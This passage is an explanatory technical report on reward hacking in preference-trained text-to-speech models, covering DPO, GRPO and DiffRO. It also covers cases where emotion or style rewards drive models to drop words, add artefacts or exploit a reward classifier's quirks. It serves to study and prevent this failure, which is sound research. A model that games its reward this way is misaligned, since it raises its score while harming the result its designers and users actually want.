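# Reward hacking and semantic degradation in preference-optimised speech generation

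## How speech models are trained and scored

In *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model with a reward that measured only speaking style. The model got the best style score of any version they compared, but a speech recogniser's transcripts of its output contained about 61 errors per 100 characters of script.

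Text-to-speech (TTS) means generating spoken audio from a given text. Current systems can read most sentences fluently in a voice copied from a short recording. It is harder to make them sound angry, tender or bored on request and in the right places. To improve this, developers increasingly train the speech model to raise a score that a second model computes. Reward hacking occurs when this training raises the score but doesn't improve, or even harms, what the designers wanted the score to measure. How this happens in speech depends on how these systems turn text into sound and on what the scores leave out.

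### From text to waveform

*CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an Alibaba system on which several later research models build. A small language model, with half a billion parameters, receives a text such as "The last train to the coast leaves at nine tonight" and continues it with speech tokens, one after another. Each speech token is one of a finite set of codes and stands for a short stretch of speech. CosyVoice 2 uses 25 tokens per second, so a three-second reading of the sentence takes about 75.

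A flow-matching decoder then turns the tokens into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. The decoder starts from random noise and moves it towards a plausible spectrogram in ten steps, guided by the speech tokens, a reference recording of the desired voice, and a speaker embedding (a list of numbers summarising that voice). At 50 frames per second, the sentence occupies 150 frames. Finally, a vocoder restores the phase information that a spectrogram lacks and produces the waveform, about 72,000 numbers at the system's sampling rate.

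The tokens come from a speech recogniser with a rounding step in the middle. The first half of the recogniser converts recorded speech into numbers. The rounding step reduces these to a few dimensions and rounds the value in each to a whole number between −K and K. The resulting combination of whole numbers is the token. With D dimensions there are (2K+1)^D possible tokens, so eight dimensions with three levels each (K = 1) would give 6,561. The second half of the recogniser is trained to recover the text from the rounded numbers, so the tokens tend to preserve the information that distinguishes one word from another.

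Speech tokens keep more than words. According to *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025), the language model in CosyVoice 2 handles content, emotional expression and duration, while flow matching mainly controls who seems to be speaking. In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the same division in the successor system, whose tokeniser they trained on emotion recognition as well as transcription. Their tests suggest that the division is only partial. With the rounding step, the underlying model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.4% on emotion but fell from 70.1% to 41.8% on the speaker's age. Accuracy on gender fell less, from 84.8% to 72.8%, so the tokens still contain a good deal of information about the speaker.

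The same 75 tokens encode both the words and the emotion of our sentence, so training that changes them to make the speech angrier can also change the words. The flow-matching decoder never receives the text, so if the tokens for "coast" are lost, no later stage can restore the word.

Some TTS systems generate the spectrogram directly, without speech tokens. Others still use tokens, for example the one in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), and most work on rewards for expressive speech concerns these token-based systems.

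### From imitation to rewards

Speech models first learn to imitate recordings. In the procedure that *FunAudioLLM* (2024) describes for the first CosyVoice, the language model receives the text and the real speech tokens up to some point in a recording, and predicts the next token. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a narrower set of recordings, such as acted emotional speech.

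The same sentence can be spoken in many ways. "The last train to the coast leaves at nine tonight" could be a warning, a complaint or an invitation, and a large corpus will contain sentences like it in all three moods. Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *HPRO*, a method for training emotional speech, argue that the imitation loss therefore drives models towards a statistical average of the recorded deliveries, with flattened prosody (the pitch, timing, loudness and phrasing of speech). Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, because a model that matched the data perfectly would produce lively and dull readings in the same proportions as the recordings. Real models match the data imperfectly and seem likely to err towards the common, mild delivery, but Nie and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not isolate the effect in an experiment.

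CosyVoice 3 provides some indirect support. Du and colleagues gave their systems emotional recordings to imitate and checked the results with an emotion classifier. The larger CosyVoice 3 model produced recognisably angry speech in 72% of cases and sad speech in 64% when the text suited the emotion, but 48% and 44% when it did not. Du and colleagues conclude that TTS systems take their emotional tone mainly from the text, as one would expect if models fall back on the usual delivery for a given set of words.

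With rewards, developers no longer need a recording of the right delivery for every sentence, only a way to tell a better attempt from a worse one. The model produces several readings, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable, though algorithms differ in how they do this. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* notes a practical problem specific to speech, since the system usually has to synthesise each attempt before anything can score it.

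Preference training works from comparisons between outputs, often made without a listener. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) observes that speech researchers often rank the outputs by automatic measures of word recognition or speaker similarity. The resulting preferences don't reflect qualities that these measures miss.

### Word and character error rates

To check whether the words survived, researchers run the generated audio through an automatic speech recogniser and compare the transcript with the script. The word error rate (WER) is

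WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the script.

If the transcript of our ten-word sentence reads "The the last rain to the coast leaves nine tonight", it contains one insertion (the extra "the"), one substitution ("rain" for "train") and one deletion ("at"). Three errors over ten words give a WER of 30%.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters and is the usual choice for Chinese. The script has 41 letters, not counting spaces. The transcript adds three letters and omits the "t" of "train" and both letters of "at", so the CER is 6/41, or about 15%. Because the same mistakes produce quite different percentages under the two measures, a CER from one experiment cannot be compared directly with a WER from another.

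Because insertions count as errors, both rates can exceed 100%. If the model read the whole sentence correctly and then repeated "tonight" twelve more times, the WER would be 120%. In the opening case, Ren and colleagues found repeated sounds at the ends of utterances, so their 61% is not the share of the script that went missing.

Neither rate measures tone, and both include the recogniser's own mistakes, which are more common on emotional speech. On a set of expressive English recordings, Du and colleagues measured a WER of 10.0% for the real human speakers and 9.42% for CosyVoice 2, which they attributed to the recogniser's bias towards standard pronunciation. Nie and colleagues found a similar inversion. Speech rebuilt from the tokens of real recordings had a WER of 7.34%, against 5.45% for CosyVoice 2 reading the same material, though the rebuilding may have caused some of the gap. A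 lower WER on emotional text may mean a blander reading rather than a clearer one, and a difference of a point or two is weak evidence about intelligibility in either direction.

### Listeners and emotion recognisers

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings of a stated quality, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The quality being rated varies a lot between studies. Nie and colleagues asked 18 people to rate 90 utterances, once for naturalness and once for how well the emotion fitted the meaning. Ren and colleagues asked annotators to rate style and role portrayal and to ignore differences in audio quality. Scores from these two studies therefore can't be compared.

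The panels are also small. In Nie and colleagues' study, HPRO beat CosyVoice 2 on naturalness by 4.17 to 4.09, but the standard deviations were around 0.3, so the difference is weak evidence. Ratings also don't record why a listener marked a sample down, so garbled words and dull delivery can produce the same score. Researchers sometimes replace listeners with a neural network that predicts quality ratings, such as DNSMOS. This is cheaper, but it can miss serious faults. When Nie and colleagues removed every reward related to the words, the WER rose from 4.02% to 13.61%, while the DNSMOS score fell only from 3.73 to 3.59.

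Automatic measures of emotion use an emotion recogniser, a classifier that takes a recording and outputs a probability for each of a handful of labels, such as happy, sad and angry. Emotion accuracy is the proportion of generated samples that receive the intended label. Emotion similarity is a finer measure that compares two recordings in the recogniser's internal representation instead of using labels. A perfect match isn't achievable in practice, and speech rebuilt from real tokens reached a similarity of 0.775 in Nie and colleagues' tests.

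Both measures depend on how the recogniser represents an emotion, which may be a stereotype. Both can also stay high when the speech no longer contains the intended words. In the opening case, emotion similarity was 0.914, compared with 0.917 for a version of the same model with a CER of about 1%. In other cases emotion similarity may fall when words are lost. In HPRO, removing the word-related rewards lowered it from 0.672 to 0.584.

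### Reward hacking and three kinds of harm

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal account. It distinguishes the true reward, which is what people want, from the proxy reward, which is what the training process can compute. A policy is a way of behaving; here it is the speech model, viewed as a probability distribution over token sequences. The two rewards are "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward.

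Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0. The true reward, which counts all three rooms, gives them 1 and 2, so training on the proxy favours the worse robot. A reward that counts only emotion has the same defect when the task also requires the right words.

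Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, no proxy is safe in this sense unless one of the two rewards is constant. The proof shows what could happen, not how often it will, and training may never reach the policies that make a proxy unsafe. They also describe a pattern from earlier experiments that is perhaps more useful in practice. The proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so early improvement is poor evidence that a reward is sound.

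*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy it was trained from. For speech, the natural base policy is the model after SFT. Nobody has a formula for the true reward of a spoken sentence, so researchers compare several imperfect measures before and after training. Speech papers therefore use the term "reward hacking" more loosely than either definition does.

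This report distinguishes three harms. Lost words, or semantic degradation, means that intended words are missing from the audio. Added artefacts are sounds or gaps that do not belong, such as noises, long pauses or repeated syllables. They raise the WER only if the recogniser transcribes them as words. Flattened prosody is a loss of expression in the delivery, which can leave the WER unchanged or even improve it.

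One bad reward can encourage more than one kind of failure. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) concerns speech editing, in which a system replaces a few words inside an existing recording. One of its rewards is the average log-probability of the new tokens according to a frozen TTS model. Silence and repetition are easy to predict, so such a reward, used alone, may favour them over the words that should be there. To guard against this, the paper adds a second reward, 1 − WER (word error rate). It describes the problem as possible but does not measure it in that discussion.

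### Early work

Rewarding emotion predates the token-based systems. Liu, Sisman and Li (2021) introduced i-ETTS in *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability*, and described it as the first use of reinforcement learning in emotional TTS. Their model predicted spectrogram frames directly. For each update they sampled 20 outputs, ran an emotion recogniser on them, and set the reward to the fraction whose probability for the intended emotion exceeded one half.

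Emotion accuracy was 82.8%, against 73.8% and 78.2% for two earlier methods, and 15 listeners also preferred the new system's emotional expression. The paper mentions no recogniser other than the one that supplied the reward, so part of the gain may reflect adaptation to that particular recogniser. Liu and colleagues worried that the model might find "an unexpected way to achieve a high reward" and lose naturalness, so they alternated reward-based training with ordinary training to imitate recordings. They reported no word error rate, so it is unclear whether the words became less accurate.

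*Re-ENACT* (Shankar and Venkataraman, 2024) changes the emotion in existing recordings rather than generating speech from text. It finds the segments that matter most for emotion and alters their pitch, loudness and length, with a reward for any increase in the target emotion's score. It could shrink a segment to a quarter of its length or stretch it to nearly double. In more than half of the comparisons, listeners picked the altered version as the better example of the target emotion. The original recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 13%, and the altered ones had a higher rate for every emotion. Shankar and Venkataraman blame the extreme changes they allowed, though the recogniser's difficulty with emotional speech could account for part of the rise.

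## Three ways to train a speech model on preferences

Liu and colleagues alternated reward training with ordinary imitation to keep their emotional model from drifting. Later systems usually build this restraint into the training objective, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO). These methods have the same goal, but they learn what counts as good and bad speech from different sources, so a faulty standard of "good" enters training in a different way in each.

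### The objective they share

Write x for the input (the text plus any instruction or voice sample) and y for a sequence of speech tokens. The policy π is the speech model in training, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before the training began. With a reward r(x, y), the aim is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of readings sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same readings. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves towards readings that the reference model would rarely produce. A larger β penalises that movement more heavily.

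The best possible policy has a simple form, which *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) gives as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The policy π* multiplies each reading's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all readings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

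Suppose that 1% of the reference model's readings of "The last train to the coast leaves at nine tonight" are garbled but sound furious, with an emotion score of 0.9, and the other 99% are clear and score 0.7. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a garbled reading by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, which raises the garbled share to about 7%. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(20), nearly half a billion, and the optimal policy garbles the sentence almost every time.

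The optimiser works correctly in both cases. The penalty applies to any change in the probabilities, whether it makes the voice angrier or deletes "coast". It limits how much a bad reward can change the model, but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### DPO: the reward disappears into the pairs

DPO began as a method for text models. It starts from the optimum above and solves for the reward:

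r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers reading y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both readings have the same input, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

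L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Training now needs only pairs of token sequences and the probabilities that two models assign to them. There is no reward model to exploit, but the preferred reading in each pair must still be chosen. That choice, usually made by an automatic rule, takes over the reward's role, and anything the rule doesn't measure is missing from the training signal.

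The loss also depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so a model can lower the loss by making the loser much less probable, even if the winner becomes less probable too. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* measured this in the first CosyVoice, with real expert recordings as winners and the model's own outputs as losers. At β = 0.1, the log-probability of the expert recordings fell by 0.348 per token, so a typical token became about 30% less probable. None of the recordings in the test became more probable. When both the winner and the loser become less probable, other token sequences must become more probable, and the pairs contain no information about those sequences.

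In the same experiment, training raised the WER from 3.87% to 4.59%. With β cut to 0.01, it reached 29.78%, and 63.02% on a second test set. With two alternative losses that score winner and loser separately, the WER stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both β settings. In other settings, intelligibility improved while the likelihood of the winners fell, so the paper does not attribute the higher WER here to the same fall in likelihood.

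A low β isn't always harmful. In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 0.01 worked best of three values when the model had generated both the winner and the loser in each pair. They sampled ten readings per text, ranked them by an automatic measure, and took winners from the top fifth and losers from the bottom fifth. Real recordings made worse winners. With those, the model could tell winner from loser 99.9% of the time after only 20 updates, which Tian and colleagues put down to a trivial difference between natural and generated speech at the level of tokens. The model had learned to recognise recordings, which is much easier than learning to speak better.

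Their best model cut WER from 4.5% to 3.0% and raised predicted quality from 3.80 to 4.23 and speaker similarity from 0.635 to 0.667. Real speech scored 4.08 for predicted quality and 0.625 for speaker similarity. Once a model outscores the recordings it is supposed to resemble, further gains are hard to interpret. Some developers have instead had listeners choose the preference pairs, in repeated rounds, to counter flat delivery. Most pairs for emotional speech, however, come from rules.

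### Pairs for emotion

Emo-DPO uses the simplest rule. It compares two utterances of the same text and prefers the one with the requested emotion. Matching the text is sensible because the rule then can't favour an utterance with the wrong words, as long as both are accurate. Some risk remains because the rejected utterance's tokens encode the correct words as well as the wrong emotion, and the loss lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

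*Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to choose the losing sample in a preference pair: a random sample, one with a different emotion at the same intensity, or one with the right emotion at the wrong intensity. The paper's own method, also called Emo-LiPO, ranks five readings of a text instead of two. The reading with the requested emotion and intensity comes first, followed by the same emotion at the other two intensities (nearest first), a neutral reading, and a reading with a different emotion.

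| Training | WER (%) | Emotion similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice baseline | 4.47 | 81.87 |
| Emo-DPO, random loser | 12.78 | 91.52 |
| Emo-DPO, loser with another emotion | 4.78 | 91.73 |
| Emo-DPO, loser with another intensity | 6.79 | 91.85 |
| Emo-LiPO | 4.26 | 91.93 |

The choice of losers nearly tripled the error rate in the worst case, but emotion similarity barely differed between the four preference-trained models, so that measure alone would have made the rules look interchangeable. Lin and colleagues don't explain how the words were lost, and they report single figures without error bars, but a gap of eight points is far too large to attribute to the recogniser's quirks.

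Emo-LiPO gives each reading a score, β log(π/π_ref), and increases the gap between every better-ranked reading and every worse one, with more weight on pairs that are further apart in rank. The paper's formula gives the pair of target and wrong emotion about nine times the weight of the pair of target and nearest intensity. When five annotators compared speech quality, Emo-LiPO won about 79% of comparisons with the different-emotion version of Emo-DPO.

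The ranking also has a weakness, because it orders the readings by the instructions given to another synthesiser, gpt-4o-mini-tts, which produced the training speech. Annotators checked the development and test sets by ear, and 91.23% of the samples passed. Lin and colleagues regenerated the failures but left the training set unchanged. If the training set has a similar fault rate, roughly one in eleven of its samples does not have the intensity on its label.

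*Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents EASPO, which applies preferences to a model without speech tokens. The starting model is Grad-TTS, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a spectrogram over many small steps. At each step, EASPO draws four candidates from the same unfinished spectrogram. An emotion scorer picks the best as the winner and the worst as the loser, and generation continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Since the candidates differ by a single step, they should contain nearly the same words.

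The loss is (β · Δρ − ΔR)², where Δρ is the gap between winner and loser in log(π/π_ref) and ΔR is the gap in their emotion scores. The loss is lowest when β · Δρ equals ΔR, so increasing Δρ beyond that point raises it, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as Δρ grows. The learned scorer is effectively a reward model, so its errors affect training as a reward model's would. When the pool grew from four candidates to eight, predicted naturalness fell from 4.47 to 4.27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to artefacts that a larger pool lets in.

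EASPO's WER was 3.74%, compared with 5.62% for the plain diffusion model and 3.83% for CosyVoice 2. This was probably partly because the team froze the text encoder and the component that sets the length of each sound. They trained only the part that generates the spectrogram, so the reward could not change how the model encodes text or how long each sound lasts.

*Emo-BPO* (Shi, Du and colleagues, October 2026), by much of the same team, again freezes the text encoder and duration predictor of Grad-TTS and uses recordings of the same text in different emotions, but it drops the DPO loss. It trains one copy of the denoiser to imitate the target emotion and another to imitate the competing one. At generation time, the system combines their noise predictions as (1 + ω) times the first minus ω times the second, which steers the speech towards the target emotion and away from the competing one.

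Neither copy is trained against a score, so training offers no reward to hack. The risk comes instead from the subtraction, which can push the result beyond anything in the recordings. Shi and colleagues therefore increase the guidance strength, ω, from 0 to 1 as the noise is removed. When they reversed the schedule and applied strong guidance at the noisy start, WER spiked temporarily.

Emo-BPO's WER was 3.84%, compared with 6.71% for Grad-TTS after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.48% without the contrasting copy. CosyVoice 2 did slightly better at 3.77%, but it scored 3.83% in the EASPO paper, so differences of a tenth of a point between these models mean very little. The improvement over the team's own diffusion baselines is larger and more convincing. It suggests that training on emotion preferences need not reduce word accuracy when both sides of each comparison use the same text.

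### Damaged losers and overconfidence

Rules based on transcripts can also reject correct speech because a recogniser transcribes it poorly. In *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built INTP, a dataset of about 250,000 pairs, to make TTS systems more intelligible. In many pairs, the winner is the reading with the lowest WER and the loser is the one with the highest. When listeners checked a sample, they judged that 46% and 47% of the losers from two of the three contributing models had read the text correctly. The figure was 75% for CosyVoice 2, which the team tested in the same way but did not use to build the dataset.

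The team worried that a model could exploit simple patterns in a single measure, so they added losers whose faults they knew in advance. They gave the TTS system a corrupted script and used the resulting audio as the loser for the original text, so no recogniser had to judge the pair. For example, "A panda eats shoots and leaves" became "A pan duh eights shots n leafs". Other corruptions moved the punctuation, which changes the pauses and sometimes the meaning.

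Zhang and colleagues used the same winners throughout, which isolated the effect of the losers on one model, ARS. Its WER, averaged over four kinds of text, was 24.47% at the start and 22.32% after SFT on the winners alone. Adding losers chosen by WER lowered it to 16.76%, losers with corrupted pronunciation to 16.05%, and losers with corrupted punctuation to 18.37%. Training on the full dataset lowered it to 15.41%, and listeners judged 89% of the resulting readings accurate, up from 71%. The corrupted losers clearly help training, but it is harder to tell whether they prevent reward hacking, because the experiment never induces any.

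Cleaner pairs don't solve the problem of overconfidence. The DPO loss −log σ(gap) approaches zero but never reaches it, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further. If the rule labels a pair the same way every time, the ideal gap is infinite and the model ends up treating a slight preference as an absolute one. In *MPO*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that preference training for TTS often degrades performance through overconfidence in rewards. They add regularisation, a further restraint on the training, and build preference sets that cover several qualities of speech at once. They report that the combination improved intelligibility, speaker similarity and prosody over their baseline systems.

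### GRPO: the best of a group

GRPO returns to an explicit reward and compares each reading's score with those of a group of readings of the same text. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, give the comparison as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is the reward of reading i and A_i is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that reading more probable and a negative one makes them less so.

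Take four angry readings of the train sentence, scored only by an emotion recogniser. The first has lost the word "coast" in a snarl.

| Reading | Words | Emotion score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | garbled | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| 2 | correct | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | correct | 0.6 | −0.82 |
| 4 | correct | 0.6 | −0.82 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.122. GRPO reinforces the garbled reading most, leaves one correct reading alone and makes the other two less likely. The recogniser may have correctly scored the first reading as the angriest.

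Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the readings have similar scores. Scores of 0.709, 0.707, 0.706 and 0.706 would produce the same advantages, although a difference of 0.003 is probably noise in the recogniser. Every token in a reading also gets the same advantage, so training equally reinforces all 75 or so tokens of the snarled version, including those where "coast" should be.

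Each update then compares the new probability of a token with its probability under the version of the policy that produced the reading. If that ratio is ρ, the token contributes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

minus the KL penalty. With ε = 0.2, a reinforced token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. The limit prevents sudden jumps but starts afresh with the next batch of readings, so a consistent error in the reward can still move the model a long way in small steps.

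GRPO can only reinforce readings that the model produces. If one reading in a hundred is garbled and the group size is eight, about 8% of groups contain a garbled reading. Hacking may therefore start slowly and accelerate, since each reinforcement makes the next garbled reading more likely.

Gao and colleagues rewarded recognition accuracy in CosyVoice 2, with groups of eight and β = 0.1. GRPO lowered WER from 4.28% to 3.71% in Chinese but only from 6.07% to 5.97% in English. Every version they trained beat the starting model for the first 1,000 steps, but GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, which an evaluation at step 1,000 would have missed.

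TTS models rewarded for correct words tend to slow down, because recognisers transcribe slow speech more accurately. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues added a penalty equal to the difference between a reading's length and the median length of its group, divided by that median. A reading of 120 tokens in a group with a median of 75 would lose 0.6. They report that the penalty prevented the slowdown and slightly improved WER in a version that combined GRPO with DiffRO. In principle, the penalty could fail to prevent a slowdown shared by all eight readings, because the median would rise too.

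GRPO is convenient because its reward can be any number, such as a score from a length rule, a pitch measurement or a listener's rating. DiffRO is more restrictive about rewards but provides much more detailed feedback.

### DiffRO: a gradient through the tokens

Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, score the speech tokens directly, which saves the computation needed to synthesise every reading first. For the reward model, they took an existing speech recogniser, replaced its audio input with a layer that accepts tokens, and trained it to recover the text. The basic reward is the log-probability the recogniser assigns to the correct script, log P(text | tokens).

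Since this reward model is a neural network, one can calculate how its output would change with each input. But token sampling prevents this feedback from reaching the policy. If the policy picks token 812 and its probabilities then shift slightly, it will usually still pick token 812. The pick stays the same until it jumps to another token, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Gumbel-Softmax gets round this. Let p_k be the probability of token k. Adding a random number g_k from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log p_k and picking the largest total selects token k with probability exactly p_k. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the random numbers but replaces the pick with a set of weights:

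w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j) / τ).

At a low temperature τ, the winning token's weight is near 1 and the others are near 0, but all the weights change smoothly with the probabilities. In a common variant, the reward model receives only the winning token, while the gradient is computed from the weights.

The chain rule then connects the reward R to the policy's parameters θ:

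dR/dθ = Σ_t Σ_k (∂R/∂w_{t,k}) · (∂w_{t,k}/∂θ).

The first factor is how much the reward changes when token k gets slightly more weight at position t. The second is how much that weight changes when the policy's parameters change. With 75 positions and 6,561 possible tokens, the first factor consists of nearly half a million numbers, whereas GRPO uses one number for the whole reading.

The gradient follows the reward model precisely, including its mistakes. If some sequence of tokens makes the emotion classifier more confident for no good reason, the gradient points towards that sequence immediately, without the policy first having to generate a complete example. Researchers use the same calculation to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. DiffRO's reward model does make mistakes. On a standard set of emotional recordings,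 it chose the right label 66.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a reference system working from audio. The developers of a later method, RRPO, found hacking under DiffRO.

The KL penalty is again the main defence. In CosyVoice 3, Du and colleagues calculate it at every position over all possible tokens, rather than from the probability of the sampled sequence as a whole. This gives a steadier signal, but the penalty for losing a word can still be small. Suppose that at five positions within "coast" the reference model gives 90% to the right token and 10% to a snarl, and the policy reverses these probabilities. The divergence is about 1.76 per position, or 8.8 in total, so the penalty is 0.88 at β = 0.1. If the snarl raises the classifier's probability of "angry" from 0.2 to 0.9, the log-probability reward rises by 1.5, which exceeds the penalty, so training on an emotion reward alone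 would favour the snarl.

DiffRO does well when the reward is for correct words. In the comparison with GRPO, it lowered WER to 3.42% in Chinese and 5.69% in English, and it stayed stable in longer training. This fits how the method works, since the gradient from such a reward mostly leads away from garbled speech. Speaker similarity fell slightly more than under GRPO.

### What happens when DiffRO rewards emotion

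Gao and colleagues extended the reward model to predict emotion, sound quality, age and gender from the tokens. The multi-task reward sums the log-probabilities of the desired attributes. For emotion control, they kept the recognition reward as well. They tested CosyVoice 2 on happy, sad and angry speech in Chinese and English. Emotion accuracy rose in all six combinations, from an average of 77% to 90%. Sad speech in Chinese improved most, from 52% to 76%.

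Each of those six figures rests on about 50 samples, so a gain of eight points is about four recordings. A bigger problem is that emotion2vec, the recogniser that scored the test, had also supplied the emotion labels for the reward model's training data. Some of the gain may come from adapting to how emotion2vec classifies sadness, and the paper reports no listening test that could distinguish this from a real improvement. The model also learned to produce laughter, sobs and breaths without any emotion-labelled recordings in the reward training. A sob can make speech more convincing, but it is also the kind of cue a policy would add to exploit the classifier, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

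For the effect on words, Gao and colleagues report a different version of the system, which they had first fine-tuned on 4,000 Mandarin recordings from five speakers. The fine-tuning had badly damaged its Japanese and Korean. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1.50 | 4.26 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| + DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
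| + DiffRO, recognition reward | 1.09 | 2.57 | 8.38 | 6.35 |
| + DiffRO, multi-task reward | 1.05 | 3.43 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

The multi-task reward still improved on the fine-tuned model in every language, but outside Chinese it lost a good part of the gain from the recognition reward alone. Gao and colleagues explain that the extra tasks push the tokens to carry information that a recogniser does not need. The goals are competing, but this is not hacking in the strict sense, because the words did not become worse than before training. It does show that training the same tokens on several rewards can weaken the improvement in the words, even when one of those rewards still targets them. The table has no row for the model whose emotion accuracy rose to 90%, so the effect of that gain on the words is unknown.

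The reward model's scores and the sound of the audio differed most clearly in an experiment on quality. The team set a target on the five-point scale for predicted quality and rewarded the policy for tokens that the reward model placed at that level. They then measured quality from the policy's tokens, from the finished audio with DNSMOS, and from tokens obtained by re-encoding that audio.

| Target | Policy's tokens | Finished audio | Audio encoded again |
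|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the score from the tokens fell by 1.62 points, while the audio score fell by only 0.07. The last column helps to rule out disagreement between the two scoring models as the explanation, because the same reward model gave 2.20 to the policy's tokens and 3.47 to tokens from the audio they produced. The policy had met its target with tokens that the reward model scored as noisy but that did not sound noisy once decoded.

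Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages. The flow-matching decoder and the vocoder learned from clean recordings, so they tend to remove noise from their input. Here that made the exploit harmless, because bad audio was never the goal. If the reward favoured high quality instead, the mismatch between tokens and audio would matter, because a policy could earn a high score from its tokens without sounding better. The decoder can't restore lost words, because it doesn't receive the script.

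## Style and emotion rewards that leave out the words

The simplest way to damage speech with a reward is to score only style or emotion and not the words. The KL penalty is then the only part of training that discourages the model from departing from the script.

### How much the KL penalty protects

Suppose again that 1% of the reference model's readings of the train sentence are garbled but furious. This time they earn a reward of 1.5, and the clear readings earn 1.0. A gap of 0.5 is realistic for a log-probability reward, since it appears whenever the classifier's probability of "angry" rises from 0.55 to 0.9. The best possible policy multiplies the odds of a garbled reading by exp(0.5/β), with these results:

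| β | Factor | Garbled share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3% | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 1.30 |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of garbled readings from about one in nine to three in five. A developer who lowered β to get a livelier voice would see the average reward rise but couldn't tell from it where the increase came from.

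Cutting the reference model's garbling rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the reward advantage that garbled readings need to reach half the output, from 4.6β to 9.2β. That advantage equals β times the natural logarithm of the odds against a garbled reading in the reference model.

Raising β has a drawback, because it also limits furious readings that are clear. Suppose that another 1% of the readings are of this kind and also have a reward of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the garbled and the clear furious readings each grow to about 38% of the output. At β = 0.5, each stays below 3%. No value of β favours one kind over the other, because both have the same reward and the same starting probability. Subtracting one point for garbled words would separate them. At β = 0.1, the clear furious readings would then rise to 60% of the output and the garbled ones would fall below 0.01%.

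### A style score for role-play

Ren and colleagues ran this experiment on a seven-billion-parameter speech model that voices characters from Chinese television dramas. The model receives a description of the scene, a profile of each character, the earlier dialogue and the text of the next line, which it must deliver in a fitting style. Emotion labels seemed too coarse for this, so the team devised mean continuation log-probability (MCLP), a score that compares a generated reading with the original actor's recording of the same line.

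The comparison relies on another speech model, which the team trained on 3 million hours of transcribed speech to predict what comes next from the text and the preceding audio. To score a reading of the train sentence, they would give this model the script, the generated reading and the script again, and then measure how well it predicts the actor's speech tokens:

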